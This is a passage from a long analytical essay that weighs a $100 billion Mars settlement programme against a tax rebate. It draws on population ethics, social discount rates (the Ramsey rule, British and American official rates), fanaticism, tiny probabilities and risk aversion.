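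If only effects on particular people matter, it would also be no worse for a government to use up resources and leave later generations poor. Those generations would owe their existence to the policy, and their lives would still be worth living. Most philosophers think this conclusion is mistaken. For this reason, Greaves and MacAskill call narrow person-affecting views implausible. On these views, outcomes containing different people can't be compared.

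"Wide" person-affecting views avoid the problem by comparing how well people fare, whoever they are. If one outcome has more people, each person in the smaller population is matched with one in the larger, and the rest are typically ignored. On such a view, discoveries that improve later lives could count in favour of a settlement programme, but the number of people it adds would not.

### Is adding a person neutral?

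Many people who reject the total view think that adding a new life is neither good nor bad, at least within a wide range of wellbeing. John Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality, and in *Weighing Lives* (2004) he argues that it can't be right.

Suppose a couple on Mars could have a child whose life would be good, or very good if they waited for better medical care. If adding the child is neutral, the world with a good life is exactly as good as the world with no child, and so is the world with a very good life. The two worlds with a child must then be equally good. But one of them is plainly better, because the same child has a better life and nobody else is worse off. (If waiting would produce a different child, the example can use a treatment after birth instead.)

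A defender of neutrality can say that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, but not exactly equal in value either. Broome replies that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because adding people can stop a real harm from making the world worse overall. Suppose the settlement programme costs every resident a $294 rebate and adds a billion happy people. The residents' loss makes the world worse and the extra people are supposed to be neutral, so the programme should be worse overall than the rebate. But if neutrality is greedy, the programme may be neither better nor worse. This kind of neutrality therefore doesn't support ignoring the unborn and comparing only what each option does for present residents.

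Broome concluded that adding a person makes the world better if their wellbeing is above a single neutral level and worse if it is below, though it may be vague where that level lies.

### Critical levels

Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed this idea into a family of theories. If w is a person's lifetime wellbeing and c is the critical level, each person adds

w − c

to the value of the outcome. When c is 0, this is the total view. A higher c avoids the repugnant conclusion, because lives that are barely worth living count against an outcome however many of them there are.

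This makes the quality of life on Mars much more important for the settlement programme. Suppose c is 30 and a typical life on Earth is worth 60. Each extra life on Earth then adds 30, half as much as on the total view. But a settler whose life in cramped tunnels is worth 25 subtracts 5, even though the settler is glad to be alive. The programme could still be worthwhile if the settlers' descendants lived well, but not if humanity survived only in the tunnels.

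The theory leads to what is known as the sadistic conclusion. Adding a million settlers with welfare of 25 each would lower the total by 5 million. Adding 50,000 people in torment, at −60 each, would lower it by only 4.5 million, so the theory ranks adding the people in torment as better. Some versions replace the single level with a range within which a new life makes the outcome neither better nor worse, but these bring back Broome's problem of greedy neutrality.

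### What if the extra lives are bad?

The total view and critical-level views both imply that a longer future is worse than a shorter one if the lives in it are bad enough. Baum thinks space colonies would usually be an improvement, except those that harm their colonists. The first children born on Mars would be most at risk. They would not have chosen the risks of growing up in low gravity, and might be unable to move to Earth if their bones and hearts had not developed to withstand its gravity. The total view implies that billions of good lives afterward would outweigh their suffering.

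Many person-affecting theorists hold that we have no duty to create happy people but a strong duty not to create miserable ones, a combination known as the asymmetry. On this view, the chance of bad lives on Mars counts fully against a programme to settle it, and the chance of good lives there does nothing to offset that. A government that held this view would want strong evidence that children could grow up healthy on Mars before paying for a city there.

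Extending humanity's future could do more harm than good in expectation, even if that future would probably go well. Suppose there is a 90% chance that future lives are worth 10 units each and a 10% chance that they are worth −100. The expected value of a life is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so extending the future would be a mistake. Nobody has good evidence for such numbers. Most people alive today seem glad to be alive, and richer societies have generally treated their members better. This makes an optimistic estimate reasonable but doesn't rule out wars between worlds or a lasting tyranny.

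Greaves and MacAskill accept that preventing extinction would not be worthwhile if the future were bad on balance. In that case, they would try to improve the future instead of lengthening it. Their main example is research and policy to stop advanced AI from locking in a bad regime. A settlement programme could also try to improve the lives it creates, by giving settlers the right to leave and a say in their government. These protections would cost little compared with the rockets and would be worth having on any view on which the settlers' welfare matters.

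## How much less should a benefit count because it comes later?

If a settlement ever saves humanity, it will probably do so long after everyone who could have received the rebate has died. Economists compare benefits at different dates by finding each one's present value, the amount that would be equally good today:

present value = benefit ÷ (1 + r)^t.

Here t is the number of years until the benefit arrives and r is the discount rate. At 3%, $103 next year is worth $100 now. Because the rate compounds, a small change in it greatly changes the present value of a benefit that is centuries away.

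| Discount rate | Divide a benefit 200 years away by | Benefit needed then to match $100 billion now |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52 | $5.2 trillion |
| 3% | 369 | $37 trillion |
| 7% | 750,000 | $75,000 trillion |

The last figure is roughly 600 times what the world economy now produces in a year. American agencies have used all three rates since 2022, so a change in the official rate could affect the comparison more than anything engineers are likely to learn about Mars.

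### The Ramsey rule

The standard way to choose r comes from Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who worked out in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) how much a nation should put aside for later generations. In its modern form, the Ramsey rule is

r = δ + ηg.

Pure time preference, δ (delta), is the yearly rate at which we give wellbeing less weight only because it comes later. Consumption per person grows at the rate g. As before, the good that one more dollar does for someone who consumes c is proportional to 1/c^η.

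After t years of growth, people consume (1 + g)^t times as much as today, and an extra dollar does only 1/(1 + g)^(ηt) as much good. Pure time preference shrinks that by a further 1/(1 + δ)^t. The discount rate has to produce both reductions at once:

(1 + r)^t = (1 + δ)^t × (1 + g)^(ηt).

Taking the t-th root of each side gives 1 + r = (1 + δ) × (1 + g)^η, which is very close to 1 + δ + ηg when the rates are small.

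For Britain, Freeman and Groom recommend a δ of 0.5%, an η of 1.25 and a g of 1.5%, which the rule turns into a rate of about 2.4%. At that growth rate, people would be 4.4 times as rich in a century, so an extra pound would do 16% as much good as it does now. Pure time preference would reduce this to 9%.

Another reason to discount is that a catastrophe may kill the people a project would have helped. In his 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern discounted future wellbeing only for the chance of extinction, which he assumed was 0.1% a year. That implies a 9.5% chance of extinction per century. The British Treasury has used 1% a year for "catastrophic risk", but Freeman and Groom point out that this covered several risks, including that of a project becoming obsolete, without specifying how much each contributed. If the whole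 1% were extinction risk, humanity would have a 63% chance of dying out each century.

A fixed allowance for catastrophe in the discount rate does little harm when the project is a road or a hospital. But a settlement programme is supposed to lower the risk of extinction, so an analyst can't treat that risk as fixed. And Thorstad's model of survival from century to century already includes the risk, so adding it to the discount rate would count it twice.

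### Growth discounts money, not lives

The growth term ηg applies only to extra consumption, and is no reason to think a rich person's death is less bad. The British Treasury accepted this for health, so it left out the growth term and discounted health benefits at 1.5% instead of 3.5%.

Freeman and Groom prefer to use one rate for everything and let the value of health rise over time. If people become willing to pay 2% more for their health each year, this approach gives nearly the same answer as the lower rate. Using the full discount rate while holding the value of a life constant would be a mistake.

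Holding the value of a statistical life constant would greatly understate the value of the lives a settlement might save. If that value starts at $10 million and rises by 1.5% a year, it will be about $196 million in 200 years, which is worth $530,000 today when discounted at 3%. If it stayed at $10 million, a life saved 200 years from now would be worth only $27,000 today. To match the rebate, a programme would therefore have to save about 188,000 lives 200 years from now, rather than the 3.7 million implied by a constant value.

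The growth term is also based on continued growth, but a settlement does most of its good in futures where growth has failed. Suppose there is a 99% chance that consumption grows at 1.5% a year for a century and a 1% chance that a disaster leaves it at a tenth of today's level. With η at 1.25, an extra dollar would do 16% as much good in the prosperous future as it does today, but almost 18 times as much in the ruined one. Weighted by probability, the ruined future contributes more to the dollar's expected value than the prosperous one, about 18 cents compared with 15.

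This is a strong argument for stored food, seed banks and anything else that would help poor survivors. It is a weaker argument for a settlement, because a settlement's main benefit would be extra lives. The Ramsey rule compares one dollar with another and is not designed to value extra lives.

### Does wellbeing matter less because it comes later?

Apart from growth and the risk of catastrophe, the only remaining reason to discount later benefits is pure time preference. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that the date of someone's happiness makes no difference to its value from an impartial point of view. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination, although he discounted them in part of his paper to see what would follow.

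Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit made the same case in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They imagine a young person dying of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. At a pure time preference of 1% a year, one death in Cleopatra's time would have counted for more than 700 million deaths today. Few people think that Cleopatra's contemporaries mattered so much more than we do, and it's hard to see why we should matter so much more than our successors.

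Even a very low discount rate drastically reduces the value given to benefits in the far future. The last column of the table assumes a constant population.

| Pure time preference | Weight of a life in 200 years | Weight of a life in 1,000 years | All future years together count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.82 | 0.37 | 1,000 years |
| 0.5% | 0.37 | 0.007 | 200 years |
| 1.5% | 0.05 | 0.0000003 | 67 years |

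At a discount rate of 0.5% a year, Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, spread over a billion years, would count as only about two billion lives today. Someone who accepts that rate can ignore most disputes about how many people might one day live in the galaxy.

But extinction can't be ignored. Suppose a settlement might rescue humanity from an extinction that would otherwise happen in a hundred years, and that 100 million people would be born in each later year. If creating a life is as good as saving one, those lives count for about 12 billion at a pure time preference of 0.5% a year. The programme would then match the rebate's 10,000 statistical lives if it had a 1 in 1.2 million chance of rescuing humanity. At 1.5% it would need a 1 in 150,000 chance. To match the 25 million lives that mosquito nets might save, it would need about 1 in 480 at the lower rate and 1 in 60 at the higher one. So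 pure time preference makes the case for nets look much stronger, but helps the case for the rebate only a little.

### Arguments for a positive rate

In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that anyone who ranks endless streams of wellbeing by a few plausible-looking conditions must have at least some preference for wellbeing that comes sooner. Part of the difficulty is that two endless futures can both have infinite total wellbeing even if every generation is better off in one of them, so their totals can't show which is better. However, humanity's future is almost certainly finite. A small yearly chance of extinction also keeps the expected total finite, as long as later generations don't become better off or more numerous too quickly. Koopmans's result therefore gives little reason to discount future wellbeing by more than the chance of extinction requires.

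Kenneth Arrow worried more about how much impartiality would require of people alive now. In the simplest model, where all income comes from investments that return 4%, a nation should save 80% of its income if η is 1.25 and it has no pure time preference. In *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999), Arrow argued that no generation has to sacrifice so much, and that people may give their own interests extra weight.

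Parfit had already answered this kind of argument in *Reasons and Persons*. If a sacrifice would be too great, we can say that nobody has to make it, without pretending that later people matter less. A positive rate is also a poor remedy, because in the same model a pure time preference of 1% still requires saving 60% of income, and it would allow us to seriously harm distant generations for our own convenience. The objection has little force against a $100 billion programme, since giving up a $294 cheque is not an extreme sacrifice for most Americans.

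William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, based his discount rate on how people behave. He chose a pure time preference of 1.5% and an η of 2, which give a rate of 5.5% when consumption grows at 2%, close to his estimate of the return on investments. He objected that Stern's much lower rate would justify giving up 56% of a year's world consumption now to prevent a 0.1% loss of consumption that began in 2200 and lasted forever. Many people would find that absurd, but most of those benefits come thousands of years later, so the example also depends on how well we can judge the extremely distant future. Market returns also reflect how people trade off present and later consumption within their own lives. The unborn don't take part in markets, and people's impatience about their own consumption is little guide to how they should treat future generations.

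Andreas Mogensen considers a different defence of pure time preference in *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive δ?* (2022). Most people think parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, so perhaps a generation may also care more about its children than about remote descendants. If concern halved with each generation of 30 years, the rate would be about 2.3% a year. Parfit had objected that partiality doesn't excuse grave harms to strangers, and that our concern for strangers should level off instead of shrinking towards zero. Mogensen replies to these objections, but finds that the argument works best for decisions the whole world faces together, such as climate policy.

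I doubt partiality can resolve the choice between a settlement and an American rebate. It could explain why a parent may spend $294 on their child's shoes, but it doesn't show that a death in 2300 is a smaller loss. A government could accept that the loss is just as great and still think it owes more to present citizens.

*Discounting Disentangled* (2018), by Moritz Drupp and three colleagues, surveyed nearly 200 economists who had written about discounting. The average pure time preference they recommended was 1.1%, the median was 0.5% and the most common answer was zero. They agreed more closely about the overall discount rate, with a median of 2% and more than 90% accepting some rate between 1% and 3%. Putting their average answers into the Ramsey rule would give about 3.4%, but the average rate they recommended was 2.3%, so many of them must have considered factors that the rule leaves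 out. Governments can use the survey to see which rates economists find reasonable, but pure time preference is partly an ethical question, and economists have no special authority on it.

### Why the rate should fall over time

Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that uncertainty about the discount rate is a reason to use lower rates for more distant benefits. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. The calculation should average the benefit's present values at the two rates, rather than the rates themselves. A dollar in 200 years is worth 13.7 cents today at 1% and almost nothing at 7%. The average is 6.8 cents, which is what a single rate of 1.35% would give. Using the average rate of 4% would instead divide the benefit by about 2,550.

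| Years until the benefit | Single rate equivalent to an even chance of 1% or 7% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 1.35% |

The high rate shrinks distant benefits so much that it soon stops affecting the average, and over thousands of years the equivalent rate approaches 1%. Weitzman later asked 2,160 economists for their preferred rates. Their answers averaged about 4% but differed so widely that he suggested using 4% for the next five years, falling to 1% for years 76 to 300 and 0% after that.

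Christian Gollier found a puzzle in this method. If one instead calculates the average value in 200 years of a dollar invested today, the high rate largely determines the result, and the equivalent rate is about 6.6%. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in 2010. They showed that both methods give the same answer once an analyst accounts for how much an extra dollar is worth in rich and poor futures, and that the rate then falls over time if uncertainty about it persists.

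How far the discount rate should fall over time is an empirical question. Freeman and Groom studied British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary ups and downs justify almost no decline. A substantial decline is justified only if growth might stay low for generations. They concluded that the rate should fall by 0.75 percentage points over a century and by little after that.

### American and British rules

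The United States has mostly based its discount rate on what investors earn. Economists call this the social opportunity cost approach, because money the government takes from investors would otherwise have earned a return. According to Freeman and Groom's technical annexes, the White House budget office set the rate at 10% in 1972 and lowered it to 7% in 1992. From 2003 it told agencies to report results at 7%, for policies that displace investment, and at 3%, for policies that displace consumption. In 2023 the office replaced both with 2%, the recent return on government bonds, and included a schedule of lower rates for the distant future. President Trump revoked that guidance in early 2025, restoring the 3% and 7% rates. The data behind the restored rates go back to before 1975 but include nothing since 2003.

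The 7% rate is hard to justify for a choice between a settlement and a rebate. Households spend most of a rebate, so the settlement would mainly displace consumption, and by the logic of the American rules, 3% is closer to the right rate. Parfit also objected that the return on investments is relevant only if somebody invests the money. If households spend the rebate, no fund grows at 7% to compensate anyone in 2226.

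Britain instead starts from the Ramsey rule, which it adopted in 2003 along with the world's first official schedule of falling rates. Until this autumn its discount rate was 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that, and since 2018 officials have stopped the calculation at 125 years, according to HM Treasury.

Freeman and Groom's June 2026 review recommended lower rates. They estimated growth at 1.5% instead of 2% and subtracted half a percentage point for rare disasters, because people should save more when the future might be terrible. They compared the result with bond yields and practice in other countries, and settled on 2% for risk-free benefits. They added one percentage point for ordinary projects, such as railways, because their benefits are largest when the economy is doing well and extra money matters less.

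The government announced in September it would cut the main rate to 3% to give slower projects a "fairer hearing" (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026). John Healey, the finance minister, confirmed the cut in the October budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, and agreed to review the rate every five years.

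Freeman and Groom also proposed a separate schedule for "social insurance" projects, which protect society against severe disasters and so do the most good when people are worst off. Their examples include preparing for pandemics and preventing the largest terrorist attacks. For these projects, they would subtract half a percentage point from the 2% rate instead of adding one percentage point.

| | Old British rates | Recommended standard rates | Recommended social insurance rates |
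|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 years | 3.5% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 years | 3% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 76–125 years | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Value now of £1 billion in year 125 | £27 million | £45 million | £281 million |

Each rate applies only to the years in its band. On the standard schedule, analysts divide a benefit in year 125 by 1.03^30 × 1.025^45 × 1.0225^50, or about 22.4. On the social insurance schedule, they divide it by only 3.6. At a constant rate of 7%, a £1 billion benefit in that year would be worth about £210,000 today.

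### Would a settlement count as social insurance?

Musk and Green both present settlement as insurance. If settlement qualified for the lower schedule, a $100 billion programme would need about $355 billion of benefits in year 125 to break even, compared with $2.2 trillion on the standard schedule. Whether it should qualify depends mostly on whether the settlement could survive without Earth.

An outpost that needed regular supplies would do well while Earth was rich and fail when Earth did. This is the opposite of insurance, so it would justify a discount rate above 3%. A self-sustaining city has a stronger case for a lower rate because its greatest benefit would follow a catastrophe. But governments are more likely to finish such a city if the world economy prospers for many decades, so part of its value also rises and falls with growth. Its scientific discoveries and technology would be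 ordinary benefits, which an analyst should discount at the standard rate.

More fundamentally, the lower rate assumes that people are poor when the help reaches them. Vaccines fit this assumption because they help a society that is suffering from a pandemic. If everyone on Earth died, there would be no poor survivors there to help, and the settlers might be no poorer than before. Their survival could be extremely valuable, but not because they had a greater need for an extra dollar. Refuges on Earth fit the assumption better, since the people inside would come out into a ruined economy that they had to rebuild.

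Freeman and Groom would probably not use either schedule for a Martian city. They recommend explicit welfare analysis for "transformational" projects and for any effects beyond 125 years. Discount rates are meant for valuing small changes to an economy whose path is taken as given, but a transformational project might change the economy's growth rate, and a settlement might determine whether humanity survives.

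Errors in the discount rate also compound over time. A benefit 500 years away is worth about a twelfth as much at 2% a year as at 1.5%, and nobody can estimate the right rate that precisely.

An explicit analysis would describe several possible futures, estimate how likely each is with and without the programme, and work out how many people would live in each and how well. Analysts would still have to choose a pure time preference, but readers could see how that choice affected the result. Freeman and Groom also want officials to publish the undiscounted benefits of long projects by date, so that people can debate fairness between generations separately. For a settlement, listing the amounts by date would probably show large costs for decades, followed by benefits whose size depends almost entirely on guesses about extinction.

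### Investing now and settling later

A government that cares about the far future could pay down debt or build up a fund now, and pay for a settlement later. At a real return of 4%, $100 billion would grow to $711 billion in 50 years and $1.1 trillion in 61 years. The larger sum would be enough to launch the cargo for a city of a million people if SpaceX meets its target price. At 2%, reaching $1.1 trillion would take about 121 years.

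If the money is invested first and spent on a settlement later, a catastrophe could happen before the settlement is ready. The risk of extinction from the five hazards is about 0.14% a year on Ord's figures, and the superforecasters' figures imply about 0.005%. Both are far below a 4% return, so on these numbers a larger programme later would do better than a smaller one now. The comparison changes if each year of work on a settlement gives engineers knowledge that money can't buy later.

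A bigger worry is that a future government would spend the fund on something else. If the chance of this were 5% a year, the fund's expected value would fall even while it earned 4%. Private funds have sometimes lasted. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, mostly to lend to young tradesmen. He expected the part left to grow for 200 years to reach about £4 million in each city. Boston ended with about $5 million and Philadelphia with about $2 million, so the money survived but grew much more slowly than he had hoped. Politicians would be far more tempted to spend a $100 billion fund than one of that size.

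Waiting is also valuable because people learn. Freeman and Groom recommend "real options" methods for decisions that involve irreversible losses such as extinction. An analyst can use these methods to put a price on the ability to decide later, when more information is available.

Suppose a city on Mars would cost $100 billion and bring benefits worth $300 billion if children could grow up healthy there, but nothing if they couldn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Building now has an expected net benefit of 0.5 × $300 billion − $100 billion, or $50 billion. The government could instead spend $5 billion on research that would settle the question in ten years, then build only if the answer was yes. That gives it a 50% chance of gaining $200 billion, so the expected gain is $100 billion. At a 3% annual discount rate, this is worth about $74 billion today, or $69 billion after paying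 for the research. Doing the research first is better by $19 billion, mainly because the government avoids paying for a city that would bring no benefits.

Building now would be better only if the chance of losing the opportunity during those ten years were above about 26%. A ban on launches, a collapse of the space industry or a global catastrophe could end the opportunity, but it is very unlikely that any of these will do so within that time.

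The same reasoning favors hurrying with other projects. Extinction would remove every later choice, including the choice to settle Mars, so measures that could prevent it in the next few decades preserve the most choices. Vaccine research and asteroid searches can start to reduce the risk within years, long before a city on Mars could survive without Earth.

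## What if the chance of success is tiny or unknown?

A programme that might prevent human extinction can match the rebate even if it will very probably fail. If we ignore discounting and count creating a life as being as good as saving one, the programme has to save 10,000 lives on average to match the rebate. It therefore has to reduce the risk of extinction by 10,000 divided by the number of lives that extinction would end or prevent.

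| Whose lives count | Lives at stake | Cut in extinction risk that matches the rebate |
|---|---|---|
| Present US residents | 340 million | 1 in 34,000 |
| Everyone now alive | 8.2 billion | 1 in 820,000 |
| Future people, on Bostrom's estimate | 10^16 | 1 in a trillion |

The case for a settlement depends on the last row. The first two rows don't support it, because a settlement would save almost nobody living on Earth.

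Guesses about what $100 billion could achieve differ enormously. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, cites Benjamin Todd's guess that spending this much on safety could lower extinction risk by one percentage point. Tarsney's own deliberately pessimistic figure, scaled up from $1 million, is 1 in 500 million. A reduction that small would save about 16 people now alive and 20 million future people, while the rebate would save 10,000 people now alive. Neither figure is for settlement, which might reduce risk by less per dollar.

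The trillion-to-one threshold troubles many people, including some who care a great deal about the future. A government that accepted it would have to fund a programme with a 99.9999999999% chance of achieving nothing. If the odds were 1 in a billion, it would have to let nine million people die whom the same money would certainly have saved. It also would be impossible to tell a chance of 1 in a trillion from a chance of 1 in a quadrillion, which would be worth only ten lives.

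### Fanaticism

Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to prefer a tiny chance of an enormous good to a sure, ordinary good whenever the enormous good is large enough. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, gives the example of a donor with $2,000. Spending the money on mosquito nets will certainly save one life. Spending it on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. The research has the higher expected value even if that chance is 1 in 10^100. A finite prize can also be enough, because a chance ε of a prize V has a higher expected value than a sure gain v whenever V is greater than v/ε, and on the total view V can be as large as you like.

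Wilkinson accepts this. He points out that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. He also argues that every way of avoiding fanaticism leads to something worse.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a story to show why it is hard to avoid favoring tiny chances of enormous payoffs. You are dying, and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then that one for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 swaps, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

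Anyone who prefers the original ticket must either refuse one of the swaps or deny, as Temkin does, that "better than" is always transitive. Beckstead and Thomas call theories "reckless" if they imply that one should take the last ticket. They call a theory "timid" if it implies that sometimes no increase in a prize, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in the chance of winning it.

Timidity also has strange results. On a timid theory, a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people might be no worse than one with a 9.9% chance of saving any number, however large. If we change the first raffle so that 99% of winning tickets save 10,000 people and the other 1% save 999, we have surely improved it. We can repeat this kind of change, each time adding a zero to the larger prize and taking one life off the smaller one. After a thousand changes in all, the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of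 saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the final raffle is better than the original, which contradicts the timid theory.

One of Wilkinson's arguments for favoring long shots relies on a modest principle called stochastic dominance: an option is better if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a higher chance of reaching some. On their own, neither a sure gain of 10,000 lives nor a one-in-a-trillion chance of a huge prize dominates the other. But the total value of a world includes everything that ever happens in it, including events nobody can affect, and we don't know how much that is. Ten thousand extra lives raise the total to a given level only if it would otherwise have fallen short by 10,000 or less. The long shot has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of success, but if it succeeds it can make up any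 shortfall up to the size of the prize. If our uncertainty about the total is spread widely enough, the long shot gives a better chance of reaching every level.

People who prefer the sure gain must therefore switch to the long shot once they account for their uncertainty about, say, ancient Egypt. Yet they know that they would switch back if archaeologists discovered exactly how good life in Egypt was, whatever the answer. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. However, the argument works only if the uncertainty is very large. In his example, a one-in-a-trillion chance beats 10,000 lives for certain only if the uncertainty is on the scale of 10^16 lives. Only about 100 billion people have ever lived, so doubts about Egypt could never be large enough, though doubts about life in other galaxies might be.

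Expected value theory could also fail to give any answer. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that the expected value of humanity's future may be undefined given our evidence, because the probabilities of gains and losses do not fall fast enough, as their size grows, for the sum to converge. The theory would then rank no real option above any other, not even the rebate above burning the money.

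### Ignoring very small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have revived the idea.

Smith argues that people can't measure probabilities exactly, so a practical rule must allow for small errors. If we may ignore outcomes with no chance of happening, Smith reasons, we may also ignore outcomes whose chance is within a small margin, ε, of zero. Wilkinson objects that this new rule must allow for errors too, so we may also ignore chances below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually every chance. Smith's preferred version lets the margin vary, so that it can always be smaller than the chance of the least likely outcome, and a government using it could not ignore the settlement's chance of success.

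Monton's reason is that we live only once. Someone who repeats a gamble often enough will almost certainly average close to its expected value, but nobody lives long enough to do this with trillion-to-one gambles. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of a great many people, and some of their long shots will succeed. This reply works better for medical research, where thousands of projects can succeed or fail independently, than for human extinction, which can happen only once.

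In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) imagines a case in which maximising expected value almost certainly goes badly in the long run. Every fifty years, Satan offers to toss a coin. Heads brings bliss to an unimaginable number of people, and tails brings fifty years of torture to everyone on Earth. The prize is so large that accepting always has the higher expected value. But the coin is so biased that, even after 20 million tosses over a billion years, it will almost certainly never have landed heads.

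For people who ignore small probabilities, the comparison depends on the threshold they use. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon put it at 1 in 10,000, which would rule out all three break-even chances in the table. Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion would rule out none of them.

A threshold also makes people easy to exploit. Suppose a planner ignores chances below 1 in a million and prefers a settlement programme with a 1 in 600,000 chance of success to the rebate. If Congress will toss a coin to decide whether the planner's chosen policy can go ahead, the programme's chance falls to 1 in 1.2 million, which the planner ignores, so the planner would pay a small fee to swap the programme for the rebate. If the coin toss then allows the policy, the programme's chance returns to 1 in 600,000, and the planner would pay to swap back. Kosonen considers this "money pump" a serious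 difficulty for ignoring small probabilities.

Another difficulty is that any outcome becomes improbable if you describe it in enough detail. Ten more years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a negligible chance. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider "tail discounting", which gives almost no weight to an option's best and worst possible results, up to a fixed total probability. But Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise rule of this kind either brings back fanatical choices or leads to circular preferences. Barrington (2022) also points out in *Deontological decision theory* that people who exclude a small risk will not care whether it becomes much smaller or the harm it threatens becomes much worse.

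Even a workable threshold for ignoring tiny probabilities might not favor the rebate. Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that the case for longtermism holds even if we ignore them. Most estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe this century are not tiny, and the future could be large enough to matter without its least likely versions. A group of donors may have a realistic chance of making the difference even if each donor's chance is tiny, and the group would do nothing if every member ignored their own contribution. This is Parfit's case of the wounded men again, with chances in place of drops of water. This reasoning about groups applies to a settlement only if enough governments and companies will keep paying for one that together they have a realistic chance of success.

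### Risk aversion

Many people would rather save ten lives for certain than take an even chance of saving nine or eleven. Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) describes this caution by replacing a probability p with a weight r(p). A gamble with probability p of yielding utility u, and otherwise nothing, is then worth r(p) × u. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which counts a 50% chance as 25%.

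If caution applies to the difference the money makes, it strongly favours the rebate. To match the rebate, the programme would then need a weighted chance of 1 in a trillion of saving 10^16 lives, which requires an actual chance of 1 in a million.

But caution can also apply to how the whole world turns out. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%. The weight on survival is then 0.9², or 0.81, and raising the chance of survival by a tiny x raises that weight by about 1.8x. The rebate's gain is certain, so it still counts at full value. The programme now needs to cut the risk by only 1 in 1.8 trillion, so caution slightly favours it. A government that cares about how humanity fares, rather than whether its own money made the difference, should use this calculation.

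Richard Pettigrew has argued, however, that a sufficiently cautious person who cares about the long-term future could prefer extinction, because survival risks a long future full of misery. Suppose survival has a 70% chance of leading to a future worth V and a 30% chance of leading to one worth −V. Its expected value is 0.4V. Buchak's method starts from the worst outcome, −V, and adds the possible improvement, 2V, multiplied by its weight, 0.49. The result is −0.02V, which is slightly worse than extinction if extinction is worth zero.

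Buchak has also argued that caution can justify dividing money between several causes. A cautious government might therefore fund a mixture of projects rather than spend $100 billion on either a settlement programme or a rebate alone.

### Tarsney's two models

Most long shots depend on a benefit lasting a very long time. Tarsney asks how soon later events would wipe out that benefit. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, while work to reduce existential risk would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation still exists in a thousand years.

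Tarsney estimates that slight rise by assuming that humanity could improve its chance of survival by at least one percentage point if it worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, and so improves the chance by 2 × 10^−14.

Later events can cancel the benefit of spending the money. A new catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money saved. Or, if the money was not spent and humanity died out, another intelligent species might evolve and take its place. After either event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. If such events happen at a yearly rate r, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt).

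If people stay on Earth and produce value at a constant yearly rate w, the benefit of the spending is approximately

p × w ÷ r,

where p is the improvement in the chance of survival. The other model, described earlier, has people spreading among the stars, with an average of 300 million around each one. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, so the benefit is far larger if disruptive events are rare.

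| Disruptive events | Benefit compared with health spending, if people stay on Earth | Benefit if people settle the stars |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 years | 0.000012 times | 0.0003 times |
| One in 10,000 years | 0.00012 times | 3.3 times |
| One in 100,000 years | 0.0012 times | 33,000 times |
| One in a million years | 0.012 times | 47 million times |

If people settle the stars, the two kinds of spending break even at the rate of about 1.3% a century given earlier, or one event in about 7,400 years. If they stay on Earth, the rate must be below 0.00012% a century, or one event in 83 million years.

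The rebate is much easier to beat. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, a $1 million rebate is worth a tenth of a life, or three years of healthy life by Tarsney's conversion. Spending the same amount on survival would match that if disruptive events happened about once every 1,000 years with expansion into space, or once every 25,000 years without it.

Nobody knows how often disruptive events happen, or whether people will ever reach the stars. Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to give expansion less than a 1 in 1,000 chance. If expansion happens, he would also give at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that disruptive events are as rare as one in a million years. With these assumptions alone, spending on survival is worth at least 47 times as much as spending on health.

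His conclusion is nevertheless mixed. People who simply maximise expected value have a strong case for the long-run spending. But on some plausible views, its advantage may depend on a chain of events with a combined probability of 10^−18 or less, so people who reject fanaticism can reasonably hesitate. On more optimistic estimates, that probability could be 10^−8 or more.

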